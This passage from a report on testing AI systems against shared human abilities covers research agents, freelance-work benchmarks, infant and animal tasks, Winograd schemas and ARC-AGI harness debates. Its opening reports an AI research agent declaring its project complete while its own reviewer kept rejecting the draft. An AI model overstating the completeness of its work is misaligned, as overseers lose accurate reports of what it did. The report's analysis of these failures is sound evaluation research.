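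Some other failures look more like gaps in the abilities all people share. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran to a tenth page, although the agents had been told the limit was nine. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its built-in AI reviewer had rejected the draft again. The agents had evidence that their work was inadequate, since the reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

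The cause of the agents' failures is also uncertain here. The study's co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become locked into an early idea. People also persist with failing projects and forget rules they read days earlier. A bug in the harness reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each reset erased some of the information the agent had gathered. Kirgis and colleagues doubted that the resets mattered much, because the agent with fewer of them did not produce a clearly better paper.

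They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. That agent found a suitable real-world dataset, but it too ran inadequate experiments and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, so it had almost no money left for writing.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Two projects are too few to establish how often such agents fail, but they do show that agents can complete the technical steps of a long project and still produce a poor answer.

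### Missing occupations and missing human failures

Work samples cover few kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out physical work, teamwork and jobs that require contact with the client, such as tutoring. GDPval also omits manual work and communication between people. Shared competences such as conversation and movement matter most in these jobs, so even a perfect score on either test would be little evidence of them. Brand and Burnham think that if AI systems scored highly, workers would delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, but would not lose whole jobs to AI.

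The selection of projects also lowers AI systems' scores. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories such as content writing because AI systems could already do many of those projects, so including them would reveal little. Developers of ranking tests remove questions that everyone passes for much the same reason. The automation rate therefore does not estimate the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

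People fail projects too, but the Remote Labor Index cannot measure how often. Its developers kept only work that a client would accept, so the human success rate is automatically 100 per cent. A fairer comparison would need a human reference sample, meaning people whose results on the same tasks are compared with the AI's. Researchers could give each brief to a second freelancer, forbid questions, and have the same evaluators judge the result. Some freelancers would surely fail, but until someone runs such a test, there is no human figure to compare with Fable 5's 15.8 per cent. Professionals probably rarely deliver empty files, but nobody has measured that here.

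A further objection is that a system can do useful work without having every human ability. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task would take if an expert let the AI try once, reviewed the result, and redid the task when the AI's version was not better than a human expert's:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

where w is the share of tasks on which the AI's version is better. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39. The expected time is then about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 per cent. For GPT-4o, with a w of 0.125, it is about 464 minutes, so using the model would waste time. With these review times, w has to exceed roughly 0.28 before the expert saves any time. The calculation leaves out the cost of rare but disastrous mistakes.

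An employer may therefore benefit from a system that never notices its own errors, as long as a person checks the work. That is a good reason to use the system, but it does not show that the system can check its own work. The expert does the checking, and the 109 minutes are part of what the employer pays for.

### What a single project can show

A project usually requires several abilities at once, so researchers cannot tell from a failure alone which one was missing. Suppose that success requires both enough expertise and noticing one's own mistakes, and that the two are independent. A system that has enough expertise for 90 per cent of projects and notices its mistakes in 17.6 per cent would succeed in 0.90 × 0.176 = 15.8 per cent. A second system with those two percentages swapped would have the same automation rate, but it would need more training in the trade, whereas the first would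 need to learn to check its work. Researchers have to examine the faulty work and the agents' logs to tell the two systems apart.

A success is more informative than a failure, because the system must have had every ability the project required. But the project may have required less than it seems. For example, an agent that gets a drawing right the first time has no mistake to notice, so its success does not show that it would have noticed one. If a critic agent found a mistake, the success shows what the worker, critic and harness can do together, and the worker alone might have failed.

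Researchers could test this ability directly by hiding a damaged file among the client's materials, recording whether the agent reports it, and giving human freelancers the same job for comparison. The Remote Labor Index does not include this kind of test, because its developers checked every brief and asked freelancers to replace missing or poor-quality files.

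## Infant and animal tasks given to AI systems

Psychologists who study infants and animals design tasks that each test one ability, such as remembering where an object went, whereas a freelance project requires many abilities at once. Many of these psychologists' tasks test shared competences, because infants and animals differ in abilities that all adults have. Among children aged three months to two years, for example, some will search for a toy under a cloth and others won't.

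The age at which children pass depends on the task. Cheke, Halina and Crosby, in another chapter of the OECD volume on AI and skills, report that infants can search for an object that has moved out of sight at around 12 months. Experimenters who time how long infants look at an impossible event find signs much earlier that they know a hidden object still exists. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of vision in AI systems, gives an age of three to four months. An infant who can't yet plan a search may still be surprised when an object vanishes.

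### A taxonomy of common sense

Cheke, Halina and Crosby asked which basic abilities a machine would need in a workplace. Employers assume that people have these abilities, just as the organisers of a chess championship assume that a grandmaster can make coffee and find the bathroom. Their taxonomy of these abilities has a physical half (finding one's way, representing objects and reasoning about causes) and a social half (learning from others and understanding what they do).

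| Ability | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Knowing that something is still there when you can no longer perceive it | A cat sees a mouse run into a tunnel and goes to wait at the other end |
| Spatial memory | Remembering places, routes and where things are | A carer finds a hearing aid by going back to where she last saw it |
| Affordances | Perceiving what an object allows you to do | A porter judges that a large box won't fit through a narrow gap |
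| Inferring goals | Working out from behaviour what someone is trying to achieve | A child sees an adult with an armful of books switch on a light with her elbow, and uses a hand to do the same |

In the last example, a child who copied only the movement would use an elbow too. The child who uses a hand has understood that the adult wanted the light on and that the books were in her way. Office workers make a similar judgement when they deal with papers that somebody has put on their desk but not with papers that have fallen there from a shelf.

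The chapter's comments on what AI could do were written in 2021 and are outdated, but its advice on testing still applies. Cheke, Halina and Crosby warn against giving AI systems the existing tests unchanged. Many tests for children are meant to diagnose problems, and many tests for animals rely on the habits of a particular species. A developer who knows the test can also train a program to pass it without the ability being tested. The researchers recommend testing AI systems like laboratory animals, in familiar surroundings but on tasks they have never seen.

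### The Animal-AI Environment

The Animal-AI Environment, a simulated three-dimensional arena, puts this advice into practice. The program being tested controls a rolling ball and sees the arena from the ball's position. Green and yellow spheres represent food. Touching a green sphere usually ends the task successfully, while touching a red sphere or a red patch of floor ends it in failure. The program loses points as time passes, which penalizes doing nothing. The arena can also contain walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and blocks that the ball can push.

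The organisers of a 2019 competition prepared 300 tasks, most of them adapted from experiments with animals, and divided them into ten levels. The early levels test whether a program can reach food in the open and choose the better of two rewards. Later levels involve obstacles, mazes, periods of darkness, hidden food, comparisons of quantity and simple tools. The organisers gave developers the arena and all the objects to practise with but kept the tasks secret. A program could therefore face familiar objects in an arrangement it had not seen before.

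Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020) that an animal researcher can assume a crow sees objects, but a program may have learned only that certain patterns of pixels tend to precede a reward. To treat something as an object, a program has to act as though the thing has a back, can hide other things and continues to exist out of sight. A program that has learned only the pixel patterns is likely to fail when the arrangement changes.

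### Finding food under a moved cup

Shanahan and colleagues recommend animal tasks for testing object permanence, including one that uses opaque cups. An experimenter puts food under one cup, moves the cups while the animal watches, and lets it choose. A simplified version has four kinds of trial, because the food can start under either of two cups and the experimenter either swaps the cups or leaves them where they are.

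| Food goes under | Cups swapped? | Food ends up | "Always go left" | "Go where the food vanished" | Keeping track of the hidden food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | No | Left | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Left cup | Yes | Right | Misses | Misses | Finds it |
| Right cup | No | Right | Misses | Finds it | Finds it |
| Right cup | Yes | Left | Finds it | Misses | Finds it |

If the four kinds of trial are equally common, an animal following either of the two simple rules finds the food half the time, no better than guessing. An animal that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of choosing correctly eight times in a row. The experimenter also has to make both cups smell of food, or the animal could find the food by smell alone.

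These controls don't rule out one shortcut. An animal could learn to go to where the food vanished, or to the other side if the cups crossed. This rule works in all four kinds of trial, and an animal could learn it from hundreds of rewarded attempts without understanding that the food still exists. The rule fails with a third cup, because "the other side" no longer identifies a single cup. Experimenters therefore pay most attention to the first few attempts at a changed version of a task.

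In a test of this kind, rooks learned to get food out of a transparent tube by moving a stick in one direction, because moving it the other way dropped the food into a trap. The experimenters then rearranged the parts of the tube. A bird that had only memorised which way to move the stick would now fail, but some of the rooks succeeded within a few trials.

Animal-AI also has hiding tasks, in which food rolls behind a wall or drops into a hole. A program that only steers towards green has no target once the food disappears. Each task has three versions that differ slightly in position, light or shadow, and one level repeats earlier tasks with new colours and shapes.

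### Children and the programs of 2019

Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from the 2019 competition. The children watched a two-minute video, practised in a tutorial for as long as they liked and then played the game using the arrow keys. They had twice as long as the programs for each task, because adults in a pilot study could not finish several tasks in the original time.

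On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent. The difference depended on the type of task.

| Type of task | Result |
|---|---|
| Reaching food in the open, choosing better food | No significant difference |
| Getting round or over obstacles | Children did better; no program passed the level on average |
| Earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | Children did better; no program passed the level on average |
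| Finding hidden food | Children did better; no program passed the level on average |
| Using blocks as tools | Both groups did poorly, the programs worse |

When food lay behind a transparent wall, the two best programs, ironbar and Trrrrr, kept driving into the wall instead of going round it. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence to reach food, but failed when it and the food swapped places. In tasks that rewarded waiting for better food, ironbar passed the ordinary version but failed a version with periods of darkness, while Trrrrr did the reverse. Voudouris and colleagues suspected that neither program could delay gratification in general and that each had benefited from some detail of the task it passed. A researcher who had used only one of the two tasks would have concluded that one program had the ability.

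These programs are now outdated. Most learned by trial and error in the arena, and their developers did not publish how they trained them, so even in 2022 the results showed little about trial-and-error learning in general.

The human results also have limits. Of the 107 children who took part, 59 finished all the tasks, and the researchers excluded seven of those for failing too many of the easiest ones. Excluding people who fail easy tasks makes those tasks look more universal than they were, though some of the excluded children may just have had a browser crash. The researchers applied the same rule to the programs. The children also played at home without an investigator, so a parent could have helped.

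### Language models in the same arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models that could also process images. None had special training for the arena. Each model received a still picture, replied with short commands such as "go forward 10 units" or "turn 90 degrees", and then received a new picture. It could send up to 30 sets of commands per task, and it tried each task three times.

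The models completed some tasks in the first two levels and a few in later ones, including the level with hidden food. They did not do better than the ten best programs from 2019 at any level, and the children did clearly better overall. The programs had an advantage over the models because they had trained in the arena, but the children had not trained there. In a second experiment, the researchers added a worked example of a simple task, with pictures, to the instructions. Results on the first three levels rose for some models and fell for others, with no notable change overall.

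For these three models, fluent conversation and good exam results did not guarantee success at tasks that young children could manage. All three date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models could do in the arena.

### Questions about pictures

Other researchers avoid the problem of steering by asking questions about pictures and short videos. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced CoreCognition, a test of 12 abilities with 1,503 questions. Some psychologists use "core knowledge" to mean the basic understanding of objects, space, number and other people that they believe infants have from birth or soon after. François Chollet also drew on this idea for his ARC puzzles. In one type of CoreCognition question, a video shows someone hiding a ball under a cup and shuffling the cups, and the model has to locate the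 ball. The researchers presented each question several times with the answers in a different order, so a model gained nothing by favouring the first answer.

They tested 230 models. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and two well-known models answered correctly. One of these models, o1, had the highest average among the leading models they listed.

| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
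|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Working out what someone else can see | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Understanding what others want | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Tool use | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Average for all 12 abilities | 87.0 | 69.3 | 74.9 |

The model o1 scored 98 per cent on tool use but 57 per cent on object permanence, so an average of 75 per cent describes it poorly. Li and colleagues conclude that models do worse on abilities that develop early in childhood than on those that develop late. The table only partly supports this, because infants learn to tell objects apart very early, and GPT-4o did that about as well as people.

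Tool-use scores also depend heavily on the form of the task. Models correctly answered nearly every question about which tool suits a job, but most programs and children failed the tasks in the Animal-AI arena that required them to use a tool.

Li and colleagues paired 45 questions with altered versions to find out whether correct answers reflected understanding. The wording stayed the same, but a change in the picture reversed the correct answer. For example, a photograph of a bridge that only seems to narrow in the distance could be paired with one of a bridge that really does narrow. A model that has learned to answer "it only looks that way" gets the first right and the second wrong. Several models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Others did the reverse. Most models scored above chance on both, but unlike people, hardly any did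 equally well on both. The 45 pairs are too few to measure each ability separately, but the results show that a model can answer the original question correctly by relying on a familiar pattern.

Some wrong answers probably had causes other than a missing ability. When the researchers added a short explanation of the concept behind each question, accuracy rose by more than 6 per cent. An explanation that short is unlikely to have taught the models object permanence, so it may have helped them use something they had already learned.

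BabyVision, from January 2026, focuses on vision. It has 388 questions of 22 types, such as following a tangled line, counting stacked blocks or finding two identical figures. Chen and colleagues took ideas for the questions from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, and left out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions.

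| | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Following lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Finding the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Finding the rule in a series of patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 per cent overall. These are the first published scores, and newer models may do much better. In one question, lines led from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and matched two of the three objects to the wrong bins.

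Chen and colleagues think such errors arise because the models turn pictures into words and lose detail in the process. If so, a model that could draw its answer might do better. The researchers tested this by giving 280 adapted questions to three image generators. The best, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3 per cent, and none solved any of the mazes. This result gives the explanation little support, but doesn't refute it, because the image generators were different models from those that made the errors and their answers were marked in a different way.

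### How easy the tasks are for people

A researcher who assumes that a task is easy for people may hold animals or machines to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner called this exaggeration of human abilities in comparisons with other species "anthropofabulation". Voudouris and colleagues give the example of a crow that bent a piece of wire into a hook to reach food. Children given the same task did not reliably bend the wire unprompted until the age of 8 to 10, even though it seems simple. In another experiment, adults avoided a trap that could not catch anything because it was on top of a tube, although they knew that things don't fall upwards.

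The criticism also applies to some claims about AI. The three-year-olds tested for BabyVision missed at least about a fifth of the questions on average, although the paper's summary says that even three-year-olds solve its tasks effortlessly. The researchers gave 20 of the questions to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 from one school. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above that group and about 20 points below the six-year-olds. Gemini therefore scored at most about 80 per cent, and the three-year-olds scored less than Gemini.

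Adults also found some of the questions hard. On the full test, the graduates got only 77.8 per cent right when they had to unfold a cube in their minds, and 80 per cent when they had to find two identical figures. On CoreCognition, people scored 71.9 per cent on questions about how objects and categories include one another. Either some of these questions were unclear or they test abilities that not all people share. Models still score far below people on tasks where people get close to 100 per cent, such as counting blocks, and a model's failure is most informative on those tasks.

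The remedy is to give people the same tasks. At least six of the 52 children solved each of the 40 Animal-AI tasks, so none was impossible for a child. But if only six children (12 per cent) solved a task, a program's failure on it doesn't show that the program lacks an ability children generally have.

### Testing the ability or the controls

A second objection, raised by the tool-use tasks, is that the test may measure skill with the controls. In two of these tasks, the player had to use a block as a hook to draw food out of a red zone. The average child failed both, yet infants of about ten months can pull food towards them with a string. Players could not pull objects in the game, so they had to turn away from the food and push the block, or back into it. The hook was also too large to see all at once. Children who often played joystick games tended to do better overall, while age made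 little difference, which is odd if the tasks mainly measured cognitive development.

The objection also applies to language models in the arena. A model received no images while it carried out a command, so it could turn all the way round and miss food that it had faced halfway through the turn. It often narrowly missed the food and had to turn back, and these corrections used up its 30 sets of commands. Children saw a moving picture and could correct their course at any moment. They could also learn from one task to the next, whereas the models started afresh each time. The interface sometimes favoured the machine. The 2019 programs received their own speed as a number, which probably helped the best two beat the average child at some tasks in the dark.

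A comparison with an easier task can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a system reaches food that stays visible in a share s of attempts, and that it keeps track of hidden food in a share h. If hiding the food makes the steering no harder, and the two are independent, then

share of hidden food found = s × h

A system that reaches visible food 80 per cent of the time and hidden food 40 per cent of the time has an h of 0.5. It loses track of the hidden food in half of its attempts, and poor steering does not explain that loss. If a system reaches visible food only 10 per cent of the time, it cannot find hidden food more often than that, however well it understands that the food still exists. The language models scored so low on the harder levels that it is difficult to rule out this explanation for their failures.

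Questions about pictures avoid this problem because they require no steering, but a model can still fail them by misreading the picture or the question. Researchers could also give adults the same still pictures and the same 30 sets of commands to see how much the interface alone lowers their scores. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest training the models on simple navigation before the test. This would make their preparation more like that of the children, who could repeat the tutorial until they were used to the controls.

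## Puzzles chosen because people find them easy: Winograd schemas and ARC

Psychologists designed most of the infant and animal tasks long before anyone gave them to an AI system. Some AI researchers have instead written new questions for machines. They reverse the test developer's usual rule and keep a question if people find it easy and machines get it wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly puzzle competition, gives this reversed rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

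Like the earlier question about a coin in a box, such a question does little to rank people but separates them from a program that gets it wrong. Applying the rule requires evidence that people find the question easy and that current programs get it wrong, though next year's programs may get it right.

### Pairs of sentences with one word changed

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010, basing it on an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language. Levesque's best-known question is about the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Because the sentences are otherwise identical, a rule such as "choose the nearer noun" gets one right and the other wrong. A person presumably decides by knowing that a thing has to be smaller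 than its container.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) set out the design rules in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The two sentences in a schema differ by only a word or two. Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun, and the natural reading of the pronoun switches from one sentence to the other. The meaning of a single word must not be enough to identify what the pronoun refers to. This rule excludes a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. The answer also must not follow from words that often appear together, such as "racecar" and "fast". Both sentences must sound natural and be easy to understand.

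Sentences that obey all these rules are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who also wrote the OECD chapter on what human tests leave out, composed most of the original collection at about three pairs an hour. For the test, the examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so guessing gives an expected score of 50 per cent.

Kocijan and colleagues list nine tests of people on these or similar questions. Average scores ranged from 90 to 96 per cent, except for 86.5 per cent on one test with no description of its method. The test takers were mostly university volunteers or paid online workers, not a sample of all adults, but the questions seem easy for nearly everyone who reads English well.

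### How language models passed

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016, with 60 pronoun questions from published texts. The best of six programs scored 58 per cent. Within four years, language models scored almost as well as people on the original collection of schemas.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A language model built for the task | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
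| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on thousands of similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |
| | People, on 143 of the questions | 92.1% |

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. To use one here, a researcher can simply replace "it" with each noun and choose the more probable sentence. This method requires no explicit rule about containers, although a model might have learned something equivalent from its training text.

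Of the 273 questions in the standard set, 37 are easier than their writers intended because common word patterns give the answer away. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A model can guess that "it" means the roof because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Elazar and colleagues blamed the high scores on clues of this kind, lenient marking, and overlap with the models' training data. When they corrected for these, scores dropped considerably.

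The method of marking can greatly change a program's score. Suppose a program relies on word associations and chooses the same noun in both sentences of a pair. It scores 50 per cent if each sentence is marked separately, but zero if a mark requires both answers to be right.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email in February 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques but no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, later agreed, concluding that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but was not an adequate test of common sense. They wrote that they had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, a machine would have to use it too. They doubted that any large set of small questions of one kind could do better, and suggested larger tasks, such as answering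 open questions about a long document.

This work established that a high score on the challenge could not settle whether the models had common sense, but it didn't prove that they had none. Elazar and colleagues studied only systems trained for the task, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-3. Kocijan and colleagues based their doubts mainly on the nonsense that models of the time produced outside the challenge, and those examples are now old.

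### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task is weaker evidence of a general ability to learn than a person's skill is. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, and could have used that ability to learn many other things. A chess program may play well because of rules that programmers wrote into it or because it has played millions of games. Chollet wrote that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" as much skill as they like.

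He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. It takes into account the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, the knowledge it starts with and the experience it needs. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled at it, but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

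A fair comparison between people and machines requires tasks for which both start with similar knowledge. Chollet based his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), on the core knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants. Its puzzles use coloured grids and no words. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

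Here is an invented puzzle of the simplest kind. Every grid has five rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue square in row 2 | Blue square in row 5 |
| Example 2 | Red square in row 4 | Red square in row 5 |
| Example 3 | Green square in row 1, grey bar across row 4 | Green square in row 3, bar unchanged |
| Test | Yellow square in row 1, grey bar across row 3 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "move down three rows". The second example rules that out but still allows "move to the bottom row", and the third rules that out too. "Fall until something is in the way" fits all three, so the yellow square belongs in row 2. Someone who thinks of the squares as solid objects will probably try that rule early. A program without that idea has to search through many more rules, and three examples may not be enough to choose between them.

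ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), the solver has to crop the picture to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole with the same outline.

### How easy the puzzles are for people

Two people had tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97 and 98 per cent. *H-ARC* (2024) gives results for a much larger group on the public puzzles. With three attempts at each, people solved on average 76.2 per cent of the training puzzles and 64.2 per cent of the harder evaluation puzzles. But for 98.8 per cent of the puzzles in each set, at least one person found the solution.

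The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, tested 407 people in person for ARC-AGI-2. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in the final test. A puzzle qualified if at least two people solved one or more of its parts within two tries.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the average human score as 60 per cent. Chollet and colleagues report that 66 per cent of attempts at the test grids succeeded, or 75 per cent when the results are averaged puzzle by puzzle. By any of these figures, people often failed. Their experience of mathematics, programming or puzzles did not clearly predict how well they did, so the puzzles apparently need no special training. But people differed widely in speed and accuracy, so the puzzles do rank them.

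A rule that asks for two successes lets through many puzzles that most people can't solve. If ten people try a puzzle independently and each has a chance p of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance that it qualifies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

A puzzle that only one person in five can solve would therefore qualify more often than not. The rule excludes impossible puzzles, since we would learn nothing from a machine's failure on them, but it can't show that people in general share the ability to solve the puzzles that qualify.

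The developers also moved the puzzles that most people solved easily out of the scored sets and into a public training set. Chollet and colleagues had faulted ARC-AGI-1 partly for a ceiling effect, since people at the higher end of the intelligence range could solve over 97 per cent of it. They wanted the new version to measure a wider range of reasoning ability. That is a sensible aim, but it is the aim of a ranking test, and it led them to set aside the puzzles that came closest to testing abilities all people share. ARC Prize (2025) nevertheless announced that ARC-AGI-2 kept "the same relative ease for humans".

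### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the single puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the designers allowed only core knowledge, so they banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected games that a player could win by pressing keys at random.

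The same paper states that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. The foundation had members of the public in San Francisco try 414 candidate games, with about ten people trying each one. Players had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two people finished all its levels, and the developers revised games that did not qualify. The average participant tried about nine games and nobody came close to playing all 135, so the 100 per cent figure combines the results of several hundred people.

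ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how people did on the 25 public games, which the designers made easier than the hidden ones.

| Game | People who played | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| g50t | 14 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 |

People finished 42 per cent of the games they played. r11l was the only game on the list that every player finished, and only ten of the 25 games had a success rate of at least 50 per cent. ARC Prize still described the games in July 2026 as "easy (and even fun) for humans". Its figures support a weaker claim, that at least some ordinary people can finish each game.

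A player may fail to finish a game despite having the ability. In bp35, several players who failed had completed eight of the nine levels. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, well under the time limit, so some players probably gave up when they could have continued. The foundation excluded people who rushed through games without trying, but it could not make everyone equally persistent.

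An ARC-AGI-3 game requires core knowledge, which nearly everyone has, and the ability to combine several discoveries, which varies from person to person. A model that fails may lack only the second, like the people who failed. Models' very low first scores were therefore weak evidence that the models lacked core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The score depends on how many moves a player makes as well as on how many levels it completes. For each completed level,

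level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the AI system made and h is the median number among people who completed the level. The score has a cap a little above the human level, and later levels count for more. A system that needs 20 moves where the median person needed 10 earns 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 earns 1 per cent. The formula rewards efficient learning, as Chollet's definition requires, but it makes low scores hard to interpret. A system could complete every level and still score 1 per cent.

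The human median for each level leaves out everyone who failed it, so a score of 100 per cent means that a system matched the typical successful player on every level. Few people would do that themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published games that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in that comparison because its own model had scored badly, but an average well below 100 per cent is unsurprising given how many games were left unfinished.

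### From half a per cent to 99.9 per cent

AI systems took about five years to get from 20 per cent to the human range on ARC-AGI-1, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76% and 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, public version | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
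| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% and 99.9% |

The two scores for o3 differ because it ran with two amounts of computing, estimated to cost $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score had risen to 54 per cent by January 2026, and models later passed the human average. Scores on each new version began near zero because its designers had chosen puzzles that the models of the day could not solve. A low first score therefore shows that the designers chose well, not that AI had got worse or that the gap between people and models was typical of other tasks.

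Astra's two scores come from the same hidden games on the same day, but with different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to select what to carry forward in visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six reasoning levels, including these four.

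| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. It adds that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score in that harness is 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement over Sol's.

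OpenAI had explained in July how a harness can do this. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record reached 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

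A claim about ability therefore has to name the harness as well as the model. A human player remembers what she was trying a minute ago without special help, and this memory is a competence all people share. The adapter supplies something similar, so 99.9 per cent is the better guide to whether Astra, with its usual memory software, can learn these games as people do. The model does much worse in the Standard setup, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should manage under those conditions, and it needs a common harness to compare companies fairly. OpenAI replies that its customers use the models with the memory features turned on.

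Some harnesses deserve more trust than others. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one with three of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of a fourth game, but the score on another stayed at 0. The harness apparently contained its developers' knowledge of the original three games, and it helped only where a new game resembled them. OpenAI's memory features, which were not made for these games, helped across the hidden set.

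### OpenAI's reading and ARC Prize's

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9 per cent as the limit of what the test can measure. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested at the launch on 3 September that people may look back and date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

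ARC Prize agreed that Astra had matched people on the test. In the adapter, at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more moves than people even after they could win, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong. But it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world is more complex and open-ended.

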